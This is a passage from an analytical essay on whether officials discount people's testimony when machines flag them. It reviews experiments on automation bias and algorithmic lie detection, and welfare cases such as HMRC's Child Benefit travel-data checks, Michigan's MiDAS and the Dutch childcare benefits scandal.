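A change in the rules would also help test this view. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the agency not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it to. Ignoring a reply would then cost the agency more, because it could not collect the money until someone dealt with the dispute. If an agency adopted the rule, kept the same software and began accepting many more people's explanations, its earlier disbelief probably had more to do with cost than with the software's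 reputation.

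## Do people see machine output as neutral, and do reviewers defer to it?

According to the injustice view, people who handle cases see a machine's output as more neutral than a person's word and side with it for that reason. Psychologists have mostly tested the belief and the deference separately, and either can occur without the other. A clerk might think a fraud flag is impartial and still overrule it. Another might distrust the software but leave its answer alone because changing it takes effort.

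### Judging a biased machine

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are more objective and accurate than humans. S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Pennsylvania State University, proposed the idea in 2008. In a 2019 experiment, Sundar and Jinyoung Kim asked 160 people to buy a plane ticket through a chat window from either a human or automated agent. People who strongly held this belief about machines were more willing to give their credit card details to the automated agent.

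In *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?* (2021), Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli described decisions that left women or racial minorities worse off, and told participants that either a person or an algorithm had made them. Participants were less likely to see bias when they thought an algorithm was responsible, because they assumed that an algorithm applies the same rules to everyone, regardless of who they are. Members of stigmatized groups assumed this too. This assumption also made participants less willing to do anything about the outcome.

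Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, report eight studies with similar results. In the first, Americans read about a résumé screener that gave applicants one to five stars and discriminated against women, a story based on a system that Amazon developed and scrapped. Some were told the screener was a human-resources specialist, and others that it was an algorithm. Later studies included a sample chosen to resemble the UK population and another of workers at Norwegian technology firms. Overall, people thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than a human, felt less outrage at it, and were less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable.

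Companies also got less credit for reducing gender inequality when an algorithm had done it than when employees had. This is easier to explain if people think algorithms have no motives, good or bad, than if they simply think algorithms are fair. An answer can be objective in the sense that nobody's interests have shaped it and still be wrong. An official could believe that a payroll match involves no ill will towards Dana, the benefit claimant with the late café payment, and still suspect that it has the wrong month.

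The findings matter most when a person's testimony is a complaint of bias. A woman who says a hiring system marked her down because of her sex will probably find it harder to convince people than if she said the same of a manager. But the participants in these studies read about patterns of decisions and did not weigh an individual complaint.

### The same decision can seem less fair from a machine

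*When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, by David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon (2020), found that people can also be more critical of algorithms than of humans. The researchers presented identical personnel decisions as the work of either an algorithm or a human. In four laboratory experiments and a larger experiment inside an organization, people thought the decisions were less fair when they were attributed to an algorithm. They assumed that the algorithm had ignored context and anything hard to quantify, and so had decided on worse information.

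Despite the apparent contradiction with Bonezzi and Ostinelli, participants in both sets of experiments believed much the same thing, that an algorithm ignores what is particular about a person. That belief reassures people who worry about discrimination but alarms people whose circumstances are unusual. An algorithm can therefore be seen as both neutral and inattentive to individual circumstances, and an official who sees it that way has a reason to hear the affected person out.

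People's reactions also depend on whether the news is good. In *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues found that consumers were less pleased when a company's algorithm accepted their application than when an employee did. The difference was smaller for rejections. Yalcin and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to take credit for an acceptance if a human assessed them, but can blame a rejection on either an algorithm or a human. An agency therefore has little reason to expect that people will accept a refusal more readily because a machine issued it.

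All of these participants were onlookers or applicants. Their opinions may influence whether the public tolerates a system, but they don't show what officials do when they are reviewing a file and can change the result.

### Automation bias

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots worked with cockpit computers. They distinguished errors of omission, where the pilot misses a problem because the computer gave no alert, from errors of commission, where the pilot follows the computer's recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues showed professional pilots in a flight simulator a false message that an engine was on fire. The other instruments showed no fire, but the pilots shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had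 never appeared.

When an official defers to a machine's flag, that is not in itself evidence that the official thinks machines are neutral. Pilots rely on a fire warning without thinking of it as free from prejudice, because it is usually right and they have other things to do. An official could rely on a flag for the same reasons. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* lists conditions that previous studies had linked to automation bias. Complex tasks seem to increase it, as does time pressure, such as a benefit official faces with forty files to close by Friday. Having to answer to others for a decision seems to reduce it.

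People can also rely on machines too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to stop using a forecasting program after seeing it make mistakes, even when it remains better than the human alternative. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, in tasks such as estimating quantities and forecasting how popular songs would be. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which reduced their accuracy.

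An official who compares a payroll match with Dana's letter is choosing between a computer and another person. Logg and colleagues found the strongest preference for the algorithm in this kind of choice. However, their participants discounted advice from people who were only guessing, whereas Dana knows which month she worked.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

To find out whether officials defer to computers as such, researchers have to compare officials who get advice from a computer with officials who get the same advice from a human. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc did this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, which had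 605 participants, the algorithm group followed the prediction no more than the expert group did.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result. It also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes, by varying the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. This suggests that the prejudice came from the participants and that the algorithm did not make them more willing to act on it.

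In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no preference for the algorithm, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They ran the experiment soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more careful. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal.

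Professional opinions can have a similar effect to stereotypes. Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers and found that they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own judgment. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. An official who already suspects someone may therefore welcome a flag that one who doesn't would question, even if both think equally well of the software.

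### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory system

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested professionals who make decisions about other people. The researchers first recruited 528 people as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could keep or return money lent to them. The researchers then used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and a "fair" one did not.

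Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. They earned more if they chose well. About a third saw no AI grades, a third saw the fair model's grades, and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals mostly ignored the grades. Even when the model rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

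The discriminatory grades still had an effect. Without AI, the professionals slightly favored women. With the generic, discriminatory model, they favored men and discriminated against Italians. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. They were as willing to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. A biased grade can therefore hurt an applicant even if the person reading it has a low opinion of AI, because small effects in the same direction add up over many decisions.

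Gaudeul and colleagues also write that professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences and followed the generic model more when it agreed with them. Their statistical results offer less support for selective adherence than this description suggests. The models changed the professionals' choices. Professionals who said they preferred a certain type of applicant chose that type more often, but the preference had no more influence with AI than without it.

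EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, took the study as evidence that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The study is less informative about AI's reputation, because nobody saw the same grades attributed to a human. The applicants also had no chance to speak. They had answered a questionnaire about their motivation and self-confidence, but the professionals saw only an "interview score" based on it.

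The generic model influenced the professionals' choices despite the warning about discrimination, though they might have followed the model more without the warning. Warnings do seem to work in some settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical context in which warning people about AI's biases and errors made them less likely to adopt those biases.

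### Greek teachers and a wrong grade

The best evidence that the label "AI" can make experts more deferential comes from Greek schools. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 working teachers to review a student's five-part exercise in the subject they taught. Teachers received a checklist showing whether each part was right or wrong, along with a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always incorrect. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had.

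For some teachers, four of the five parts were right, so the student deserved an 8 and the grade was three points too harsh. For others, only one part was right, so the student deserved a 2 and the grade was three points too generous. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the student should get. The researchers measured how much error remained:

remaining error = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

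A teacher who kept the harsh 5 would have a remaining error of |5 − 8| = 3, and one who raised it to 7 would have a remaining error of 1.

When the harsh grade came from a colleague, teachers removed more than half of the error, leaving an average of 1.39 points. When it came from AI, they removed slightly less than half, leaving 1.59 points. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for factors such as the teachers' subjects and counties, the researchers estimated a difference of about 0.30 points, which is the 22% they report (95% confidence interval roughly 8% to 36%). On the 10-point grading scale, the AI label lowered the average student's grade by a fraction of a point. That could matter to a student near a pass mark, but teachers were far from simply accepting the AI grade.

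With generous grades, the label made no clear difference. The remaining error averaged 1.94 points when the grade was labeled as a colleague's and 1.82 when it was labeled as AI's. On its own, this estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, when the researchers analyzed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and generous grades.

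Teachers corrected less of the error when it was generous than when it was harsh, regardless of its source. They therefore tended to favor students, but the AI label made them less lenient when the error was harsh. When people contest a result, it is usually an adverse one, such as a fraud flag or a high risk score, so harsh errors matter most for whether anyone listens to them.

### Deference without trust

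The teachers rated the grader on ability, fairness, good intentions, responsibility, and how well they understood its reasons. AI got worse ratings than a colleague, whether the grade was harsh or generous. On a separate question about whether AI could grade fairly, the teachers' average answer was almost exactly neutral (0.03 on a scale from −5 to +5). They were slightly unwilling to let it grade at all (−1.03).

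Many of the teachers who added comments objected that AI cannot take account of a student's circumstances. One asked whether it could tell that a student had been ill or had missed lessons because teachers were absent. A student would know these facts and might mention them if asked. The teachers seem to have shared the worry that Newman and colleagues identified, but they still deferred to the harsh AI grade. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Eric Dolan for PsyPost's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) that this gap between opinions and behavior was the most surprising result.

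Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take strictness as a sign of competence in a machine. The paper supports this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. It attributes 73% of the AI label's effect to teachers' ratings of the grader's ability and 47% to their ratings of its responsibility. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each separately and the ratings overlap.

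The ratings do not fit this explanation well. The effect that passes through ability is the product of two numbers: how much the AI label changes the ability rating, and how much a higher ability rating changes the remaining error. If strictness made AI seem more competent than a colleague, both numbers would be positive. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the grade was harsh, although the gap was smaller than when it was generous. The first number would then be negative, and the product could be positive only if teachers who thought less of the grader corrected it less. Teachers also rated ability after choosing a grade, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit their choice.

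The experiment is therefore good evidence that the label matters, but only weak evidence of why. It counts against one version of the injustice view, in which people defer to machines because they think machines are fairer, because the teachers thought this machine was less fair than a colleague. Perhaps some assumed that an odd grade from a machine reflected a rule they had overlooked, while an odd grade from a colleague was a mistake.

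The pattern seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' estimates overlap. If the pattern is real, an agency can't assume that staff who are comfortable with computers will be best at catching the computers' mistakes.

The checklist made the right grade easy to find, so not knowing it cannot explain the teachers' result. Officials rarely have such a clear guide, and uncertainty might make them rely more on the machine or more on their own judgment. The student also had no chance to tell the teachers, for example, that the grader had misread an answer.

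### When the output calls someone a liar

Lie-detection experiments come closer to Dana's situation, because they set a machine's verdict against what a person has said. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues had people write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. They trained a language model to tell the two apart, and it was right 67% of the time. It correctly identified 81% of the lies but only 53% of the true statements, so it labeled nearly half of the true statements as lies.

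Another 2,040 people each judged one statement. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer and knew that accusing the writer of lying could cost the writer a bonus. They also knew that half of the statements were lies. Without the algorithm, they accused only 19% of writers and were right about half the time.

When everyone saw the algorithm's verdict, accusations rose to 30%. People agreed with 87% of its "true" verdicts but only 40% of its "lie" verdicts. Another group could buy the verdict for £0.05. About a third did, and they followed 85% of the "lie" verdicts. These buyers were not much more suspicious to begin with. In a further group, where people could ask for a verdict but did not get one, those who asked accused 28% of writers, not significantly more than the 21% among those who did not ask.

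An honest writer therefore did worse once the algorithm had labelled her a liar, and much worse if the judge had bought that verdict. An official who runs an extra check on a claimant resembles the judges who bought a verdict, while one who sees a flag on every suspicious file resembles those who got one automatically. Judges who bought a verdict tended to believe that the algorithm was better than the average person and better than themselves. Neither judges' belief in its overall accuracy nor the guilt they expected to feel about a false accusation predicted whether they bought one. This is some evidence that how a machine's reputation compares with people's affects whether officials use it, though the judges who bought a verdict may have differed in other ways.

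It is less clear that the judges treated the writers unjustly. Of every 100 people the algorithm called liars, about 63 were lying and 37 were telling the truth. A judge who wanted to be right as often as possible should therefore have accused all 100, and judges who got verdicts automatically became more accurate, at 56% compared with 46%. By that standard, judges who ignored the verdict gave writers too much credibility. But accusing everyone the algorithm called a liar meant accusing the 37 truthful writers too, and writers had no chance to answer the verdict or offer evidence.

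Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found even more resistance. They showed 373 people accounts of things like car accidents, surgery and missed deadlines at work, and explained why each writer might have lied, for example to get more money from an insurer. Each account came with a verdict and a confidence level from an invented AI model. The model was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

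People followed the accurate model more than the inaccurate one. But they departed from a model's verdicts more as its stated confidence rose, especially when the verdict was that the writer was lying. Their involvement either made the results worse than the model's own or made no difference. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overestimating how well they can detect lies. They also point to the social consequences of accusing someone and to truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious.

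People resist a harsh verdict about a stranger's honesty, but teachers let a harsh grade stand. One possible reason is that judging someone dishonest requires accusing them, whereas a teacher can leave a 5 unchanged without accusing anyone. The grade was also already in place, so changing it took a deliberate decision. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it would fit Robodebt, where staff could raise a debt without deciding that a recipient was lying. An agency could make use of people's reluctance to accuse by requiring an official to state in writing that the claimant's account is false before a debt takes effect.

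### Decisions in real offices

Participants in an experiment may take less care than officials whose decisions have consequences. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied real admissions decisions on 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10, based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy that gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, then randomly chose which model's score the officer saw.

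Applicants who happened to get the higher of the two models' scores did not have a meaningfully better chance of admission, even when the models strongly disagreed. This suggests that the officers did not treat the score as authoritative. They also read recommendation letters and the applicants' own accounts in their essays. The university had told them to use the score as a rough guide to which applications to read first, and no score led to automatic admission or rejection. Their situation differs from that of officials who receive a flag with a debt already attached.

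Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to override some of their risk tool's recommendations, which made the recommendations harder to ignore. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that the screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the tool displayed a wrong estimate of a family's risk, although nobody had told them which scores were wrong. They could read the allegation and look up the family's records, which apparently gave them enough information to notice that something was wrong.

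Lee and colleagues also describe a trial at Georgia State University in which academic advisers used an algorithm to find students who needed help. About two-thirds of the advisers' interventions seem to have relied on information the algorithm did not have. But they also cite Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring a system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Studies of judges who use risk scores have also produced mixed results.

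In the offices where people corrected the machine, staff had other information about the person, and reading it was part of their job. They didn't need to distrust computers to make corrections. Having other information doesn't guarantee that staff will listen to the affected person, though. The Allegheny screeners learned about families from callers and files, and seldom from the families themselves.

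### The missing comparison

None of the main experiments both compares a machine with a human who gives the same output and includes the affected person's own account. Researchers need both to show that AI's reputation makes officials discount what people say.

| Experiment | Same output from a human, for comparison? | Affected person's own account? |
|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, predictions about teachers | Yes | No |
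| Goulas and colleagues, wrong grades | Yes | No |
| Gaudeul and colleagues, hiring and lending | No | Only as an interview score |
| Lee and colleagues, college admissions | No | Yes, in essays written before the score |
| von Schenk and colleagues, weekend plans | No | Yes |
| Loconte and colleagues, accidents and excuses | No | Yes |

The lie-detection experiments had no group of judges who got the same verdicts from a human. If a trained interviewer had called the same writers liars, judges might have accused even more of them. The Greek experiment included a human comparison but no reply from the student, and a reply might have removed the AI label's effect or made it larger.

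Telling benefit officials that either a computer or a colleague had found a discrepancy would supply the human comparison. To measure the effect of testimony as well, researchers would include the claimant's reply in only half the files from each source, then ask every official how likely it is that the claimant owes nothing. If *P* is the average answer in each group, the quantity of interest is:

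*D* = [*P*(colleague, reply) − *P*(colleague, no reply)] − [*P*(computer, reply) − *P*(computer, no reply)]

Suppose that without a reply, officials give the claimant a 30% chance of owing nothing, whether a colleague or a computer found the discrepancy. A reply raises this to 60% against the colleague but only to 45% against the computer. Then *D* = 30 − 15 = 15 percentage points, so the same reply counted for less against the computer. If *D* were zero, officials might still side with the computer more often, but the reply would have the same effect against either source.

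The officials might assume that computers make fewer mistakes. To rule this out, the researchers would tell everyone that the source, whether computer or colleague, had been right in the same share of past cases. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used this kind of control with 372 Danish doctors, who saw an equally accurate signal labeled as either an AI prediction or a common urine test. The researchers would also measure belief in the machine heuristic well before the officials saw any files, so that the decisions could not influence the answers. If the reputation for neutrality is the cause, *D* should be larger among officials who believe more strongly in the heuristic.

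Even a large *D* would not show which officials were right. If 60% of claimants who give such a reply owe nothing, officials who face a computer impose a credibility deficit of 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, and those who face a colleague impose none. If only 45% owe nothing, officials are too ready to believe claimants who contradict a colleague, and the computer makes them more accurate. The researchers would therefore have to find out what the claimants had earned. It would be better to take a random sample of flagged claims and get the payslips from the employers than to use files from successful appeals, because people who win appeals tend to have good evidence.

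## Welfare: who was right when records and claimants disagreed?

Even an accurate tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an agency pays 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 (2%) are ineligible. Its tool flags 80% of the ineligible claimants and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. That makes 160 correct flags and 490 wrong ones, so an official who takes every flag as proof will be wrong about 75% of the people flagged.

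Now suppose a flagged claimant denies the charge. Ineligible people may deny it less often than eligible people, since some admit the mistake or ignore the letter. If 99% of eligible people and 60% of ineligible people deny it, then:

P(ineligible | flag and denial) = (160 × 0.60) ÷ (160 × 0.60 + 490 × 0.99) = 96 ÷ 581 ≈ 17%

The denial lowers the chance that the claimant is ineligible from 25% to about 17%. If both groups deny the charge equally often, the chance stays at 25% and the official learns nothing from the denial. Even then, the official has no reason to call it a lie, because three-quarters of the people who deny the charge are telling the truth.

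Documents can matter much more. Suppose half of the eligible people, but only 2% of the ineligible ones, can produce a payslip that settles the question. Having a payslip then cuts the chance of ineligibility to about 1%, and not having one raises it to 39%. Most people without a payslip are still eligible, so an agency that stops their benefits for lack of proof will usually be wrong.

### Flights and Child Benefit

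These rates are invented, but a recent British case provides real ones. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying for years after the family moves abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC used Home Office travel data to try to find these families.

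The data had known weaknesses. Airlines supply passengers' details before departure, so a canceled vacation can look like a trip abroad. HMRC used only flight data at first, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared not to have returned. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could not establish where anyone lived and was only a starting point for enquiries.

HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 with a random sample of 200,000 Child Benefit claimants. The Home Office identified those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll tax records for signs of a current UK job and dropped 527 people without contacting them. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, suspended their payments immediately, and found 61% ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

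### The dropped employment check

When HMRC expanded the program in August 2025, it began suspending payments without first checking the PAYE records it already held. The experienced compliance staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. Staff had decided at a workshop in May to move the check to the end of the process.

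The same workshop approved a longer letter, with 14 pages and more than 70 questions, for people who had traveled to most other European countries. The Home Office's search also now covered five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout began. As a result, some parents had to account for an absence that had ended before their child was born.

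By the end of October, HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries. It gave claimants a month to send return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records. A parent who had canceled her trip would have had no return ticket to send, and neither would one who flew out of Belfast, came back through Dublin and drove home across the border. In a September 2026 letter, HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 (90%) of the 826 customers HMRC investigated in Northern Ireland turned out to be eligible (Marks, 2026).

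HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, had decided to suspend payments. HMRC also knew the travel data was not proof, since it had designed the PAYE check to deal with the data's weaknesses. It dropped the check because it lacked suitable staff, and no senior official was responsible for approving the change. This is good evidence for the institutional view. *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* (Dunton, 2025) reports that HMRC said it had "streamlined" the process.

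HMRC had expected eligible claimants to face only a small administrative burden. Between August 2025 and February 2026, it handled more than 22,500 calls from people in the first rollout. By mid-November it had run a simpler PAYE check on the open cases and automatically restarted 5,327 payments. It also apologized, gave people four more weeks to reply, and let them confirm by phone, without sending documents, that they still qualified.

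### Counting who was right

The National Audit Office compared the results of the pilot and the first rollout as they stood in April 2026:

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed after a PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

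Together, the people HMRC confirmed as eligible and those it removed after a PAYE check number 14,156, or 59% of the first rollout. HMRC's earlier figures were higher. *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Marks told MPs in January 2026 that 17,048 of the 23,794 parents, or 72%, were legitimate claimants. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* also reported that HMRC had wrongly suspended payments to more than 17,000 families.

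Part of the reason for the change is that HMRC finished the easy cases first. People with a UK job or a ready answer could clear themselves quickly, while HMRC waited for replies from the rest. Figures in Marks's September letter show how much this matters:

| End of month | Cases closed | Share of closed cases found ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 11,800 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
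| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 39% |

Anyone who had judged the travel data in November would have thought it almost worthless.

Timing doesn't explain everything, though. The September letter gives the number confirmed as eligible by January as 13,100, about 4,000 fewer than Marks told MPs that month, and does not explain the difference. According to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a letter HMRC sent in March, "assured" figures had revealed more error and fraud than the interim reports. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) describes the January figure as the share of cases in which HMRC had reinstated payments. Perhaps HMRC restarted some payments and later decided that the families did not qualify.

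The 38% counted as ineligible may include eligible parents who missed a letter or found the form too daunting, because HMRC ended payments to claimants who never replied. It probably includes many more people who had left the country. The number counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as HMRC reconsidered some decisions.

By July, HMRC had found that roughly two in five of the people it investigated using travel data were ineligible. That is a much higher rate than anyone would expect among claimants in general, and HMRC estimates that it saved £60 million. But HMRC had also suspended payments to about 14,400 families who qualified. The accuracy view can justify asking all 23,794 families where they lived, but not suspending their payments before they could answer.

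### What a telephone call was worth

HMRC thinks the share of ineligible claimants fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the first rollout because it accepted people's word over the telephone. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made eligibility easier to confirm. If HMRC is right, some callers said they lived in the UK when they did not.

The telephone calls can't explain the whole fall, because PAYE checks removed 22% of people in the first rollout and only 13% in the pilot. The rollout's check was less thorough and tended to favor claimants, but it relied on employers' records rather than anyone's word. Among the remaining people whose cases were decided, 61% were ineligible in the pilot and 51% in the first rollout. The calls and the five-year search, which brought in people whose absence had ended long before, may each account for some of that ten-point gap.

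How far HMRC should believe a caller depends on whether the call produces details it can check. If 54% of flagged people are ineligible, and flagged people deny it at the rates in the first example, a denial lowers the chance of ineligibility only to 42%, so a bare "I live here" is weak evidence. But an official can ask which school the child attends and then ring the school. HMRC could also estimate how many callers misled it by checking a random sample of those it believed.

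HMRC had invited claimants to telephone interviews early in the pilot, but few attended and it dropped the interviews. Claimants may have been more willing to talk in the autumn of 2025 because they were the ones calling, often after losing their income.

### The redesign and its results

HMRC restarted the program in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments and another month before it decides. Staff check PAYE records before writing to anyone. They also exclude parents whose child was born after the absence and people in Northern Ireland who traveled to Ireland. The travel data now includes ferries and Channel Tunnel trains. HMRC now asks for two documents, return tickets and bank statements, instead of four, and since April people have been able to submit them online.

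At first, HMRC opened only 50 cases a week, had a separate team check every one, and called claimants to offer help. By late July, it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and moved the program into normal operation. Marks reports that HMRC had closed about 650 of these enquiries and found almost half of those claimants ineligible.

Marks compares this with the 39% in the first rollout and concludes that the program still finds many ineligible claims. But the cases behind the 39% include people whom PAYE checks cleared, and the new process excludes such people from the start. The 51% among the other decided cases in the first rollout is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that the new process is not yet better at picking out ineligible people among those it contacts. That could change, since the cases that closed fastest in the first rollout were mostly eligible. The clearest improvement is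 that an eligible parent who replies promptly no longer loses any money while HMRC decides.

HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, it proposes looking further back for people who may have left, with safeguards to exclude absences that ended before a claim began. Older trips are harder to document, so this could again leave truthful people without proof.

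### MiDAS and the multiple-choice explanation

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let software decide that people had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claims with employers' records and issued many fraud findings that no employee had reviewed. The system could average the quarterly wages that employers reported across the weeks, which risked the same error as in Robodebt.

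MiDAS sent people a questionnaire that asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. They chose from a list of answers, one of which was that they needed the money. A former claimant with an unusual explanation had little chance of conveying it this way, even if a person had read the answers.

Many people never saw the questions. The agency often posted them to an online account that claimants had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If claimants did not answer within about ten days, the system could treat that as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty was up to four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

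Failing to reply, like denying an accusation, is evidence of ineligibility only if ineligible people are more likely than eligible people to do it. HMRC had some reason to think they were, since a family that has moved to Spain may not receive letters sent to its old address in Leeds. Michigan had much less reason, because people who had found work and stopped using the website were likely to miss the questions whether or not they had claimed honestly.

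The agency later reviewed its decisions and found that 85% of about 40,000 fraud findings made by the system alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 that involved staff. Staff may have caught many of the system's errors, but the agency didn't assign cases to them at random, so they may have handled stronger cases. Fraud also requires intent, so some of the people cleared may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

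### Dutch parents who sent the paperwork

Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal often replied with contracts and bank statements, but this made little difference. The tax authority's benefits office paid parents an allowance in advance and checked afterwards that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. For years, if parents could not prove they had paid all of their share, the office demanded the whole year's allowance back. If childcare cost €12,000 and the allowance covered €10,000, a mother who had paid €1,500 of her €2,000 share would owe the office €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

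Under that rule, an official could believe everything the mother said and still send her the bill, because the law made her testimony irrelevant. A more sympathetic hearing would not have helped her unless the official had the power to reduce the debt.

Other parents failed because officials would not tell them what to prove. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families who used a childminding agency that the office suspected of fraud. The office had stopped their allowances before investigating them individually. When parents sent documents, it often replied that the evidence was insufficient without saying what was missing.

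From 2013, the office also used a risk model, trained on past applications, to select new ones for review. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score, so they had no specific suspicion to put to the applicant. The model cannot account for the whole scandal, however, because the office found many of the families by investigating childminding agencies.

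*Epistemic Injustice and Government Information Systems* (Hulstijn, Dong and Markovich, 2024) compares the Dutch case with Robodebt. It defines epistemic injustice as unfair decisions that result from differences in what groups of people know, and divides it into testimonial, hermeneutical, distributional and content-focused kinds. This definition fits parents who lacked the information they needed to answer the office, but it is much broader than Fricker's and could cover almost any agency that explains itself badly. The office's use of nationality is closer to the prejudice Fricker had in mind.

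A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. That number does not show how many had their paperwork in order, because parents could also qualify if the office had treated them too harshly for a real mistake.

### Disability appeals and oral evidence

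British disability benefits show how much a claimant's account can affect a decision once someone listens to it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Personal Independence Payment (PIP) to people who need help with daily activities or getting around. A health professional assesses the claimant and recommends points for activities such as washing, cooking and walking. A DWP official then decides the claim, usually in line with the assessor's report. In these disputes, a person produces the record that contradicts the claimant, so a computer's reputation for objectivity can't explain the result.

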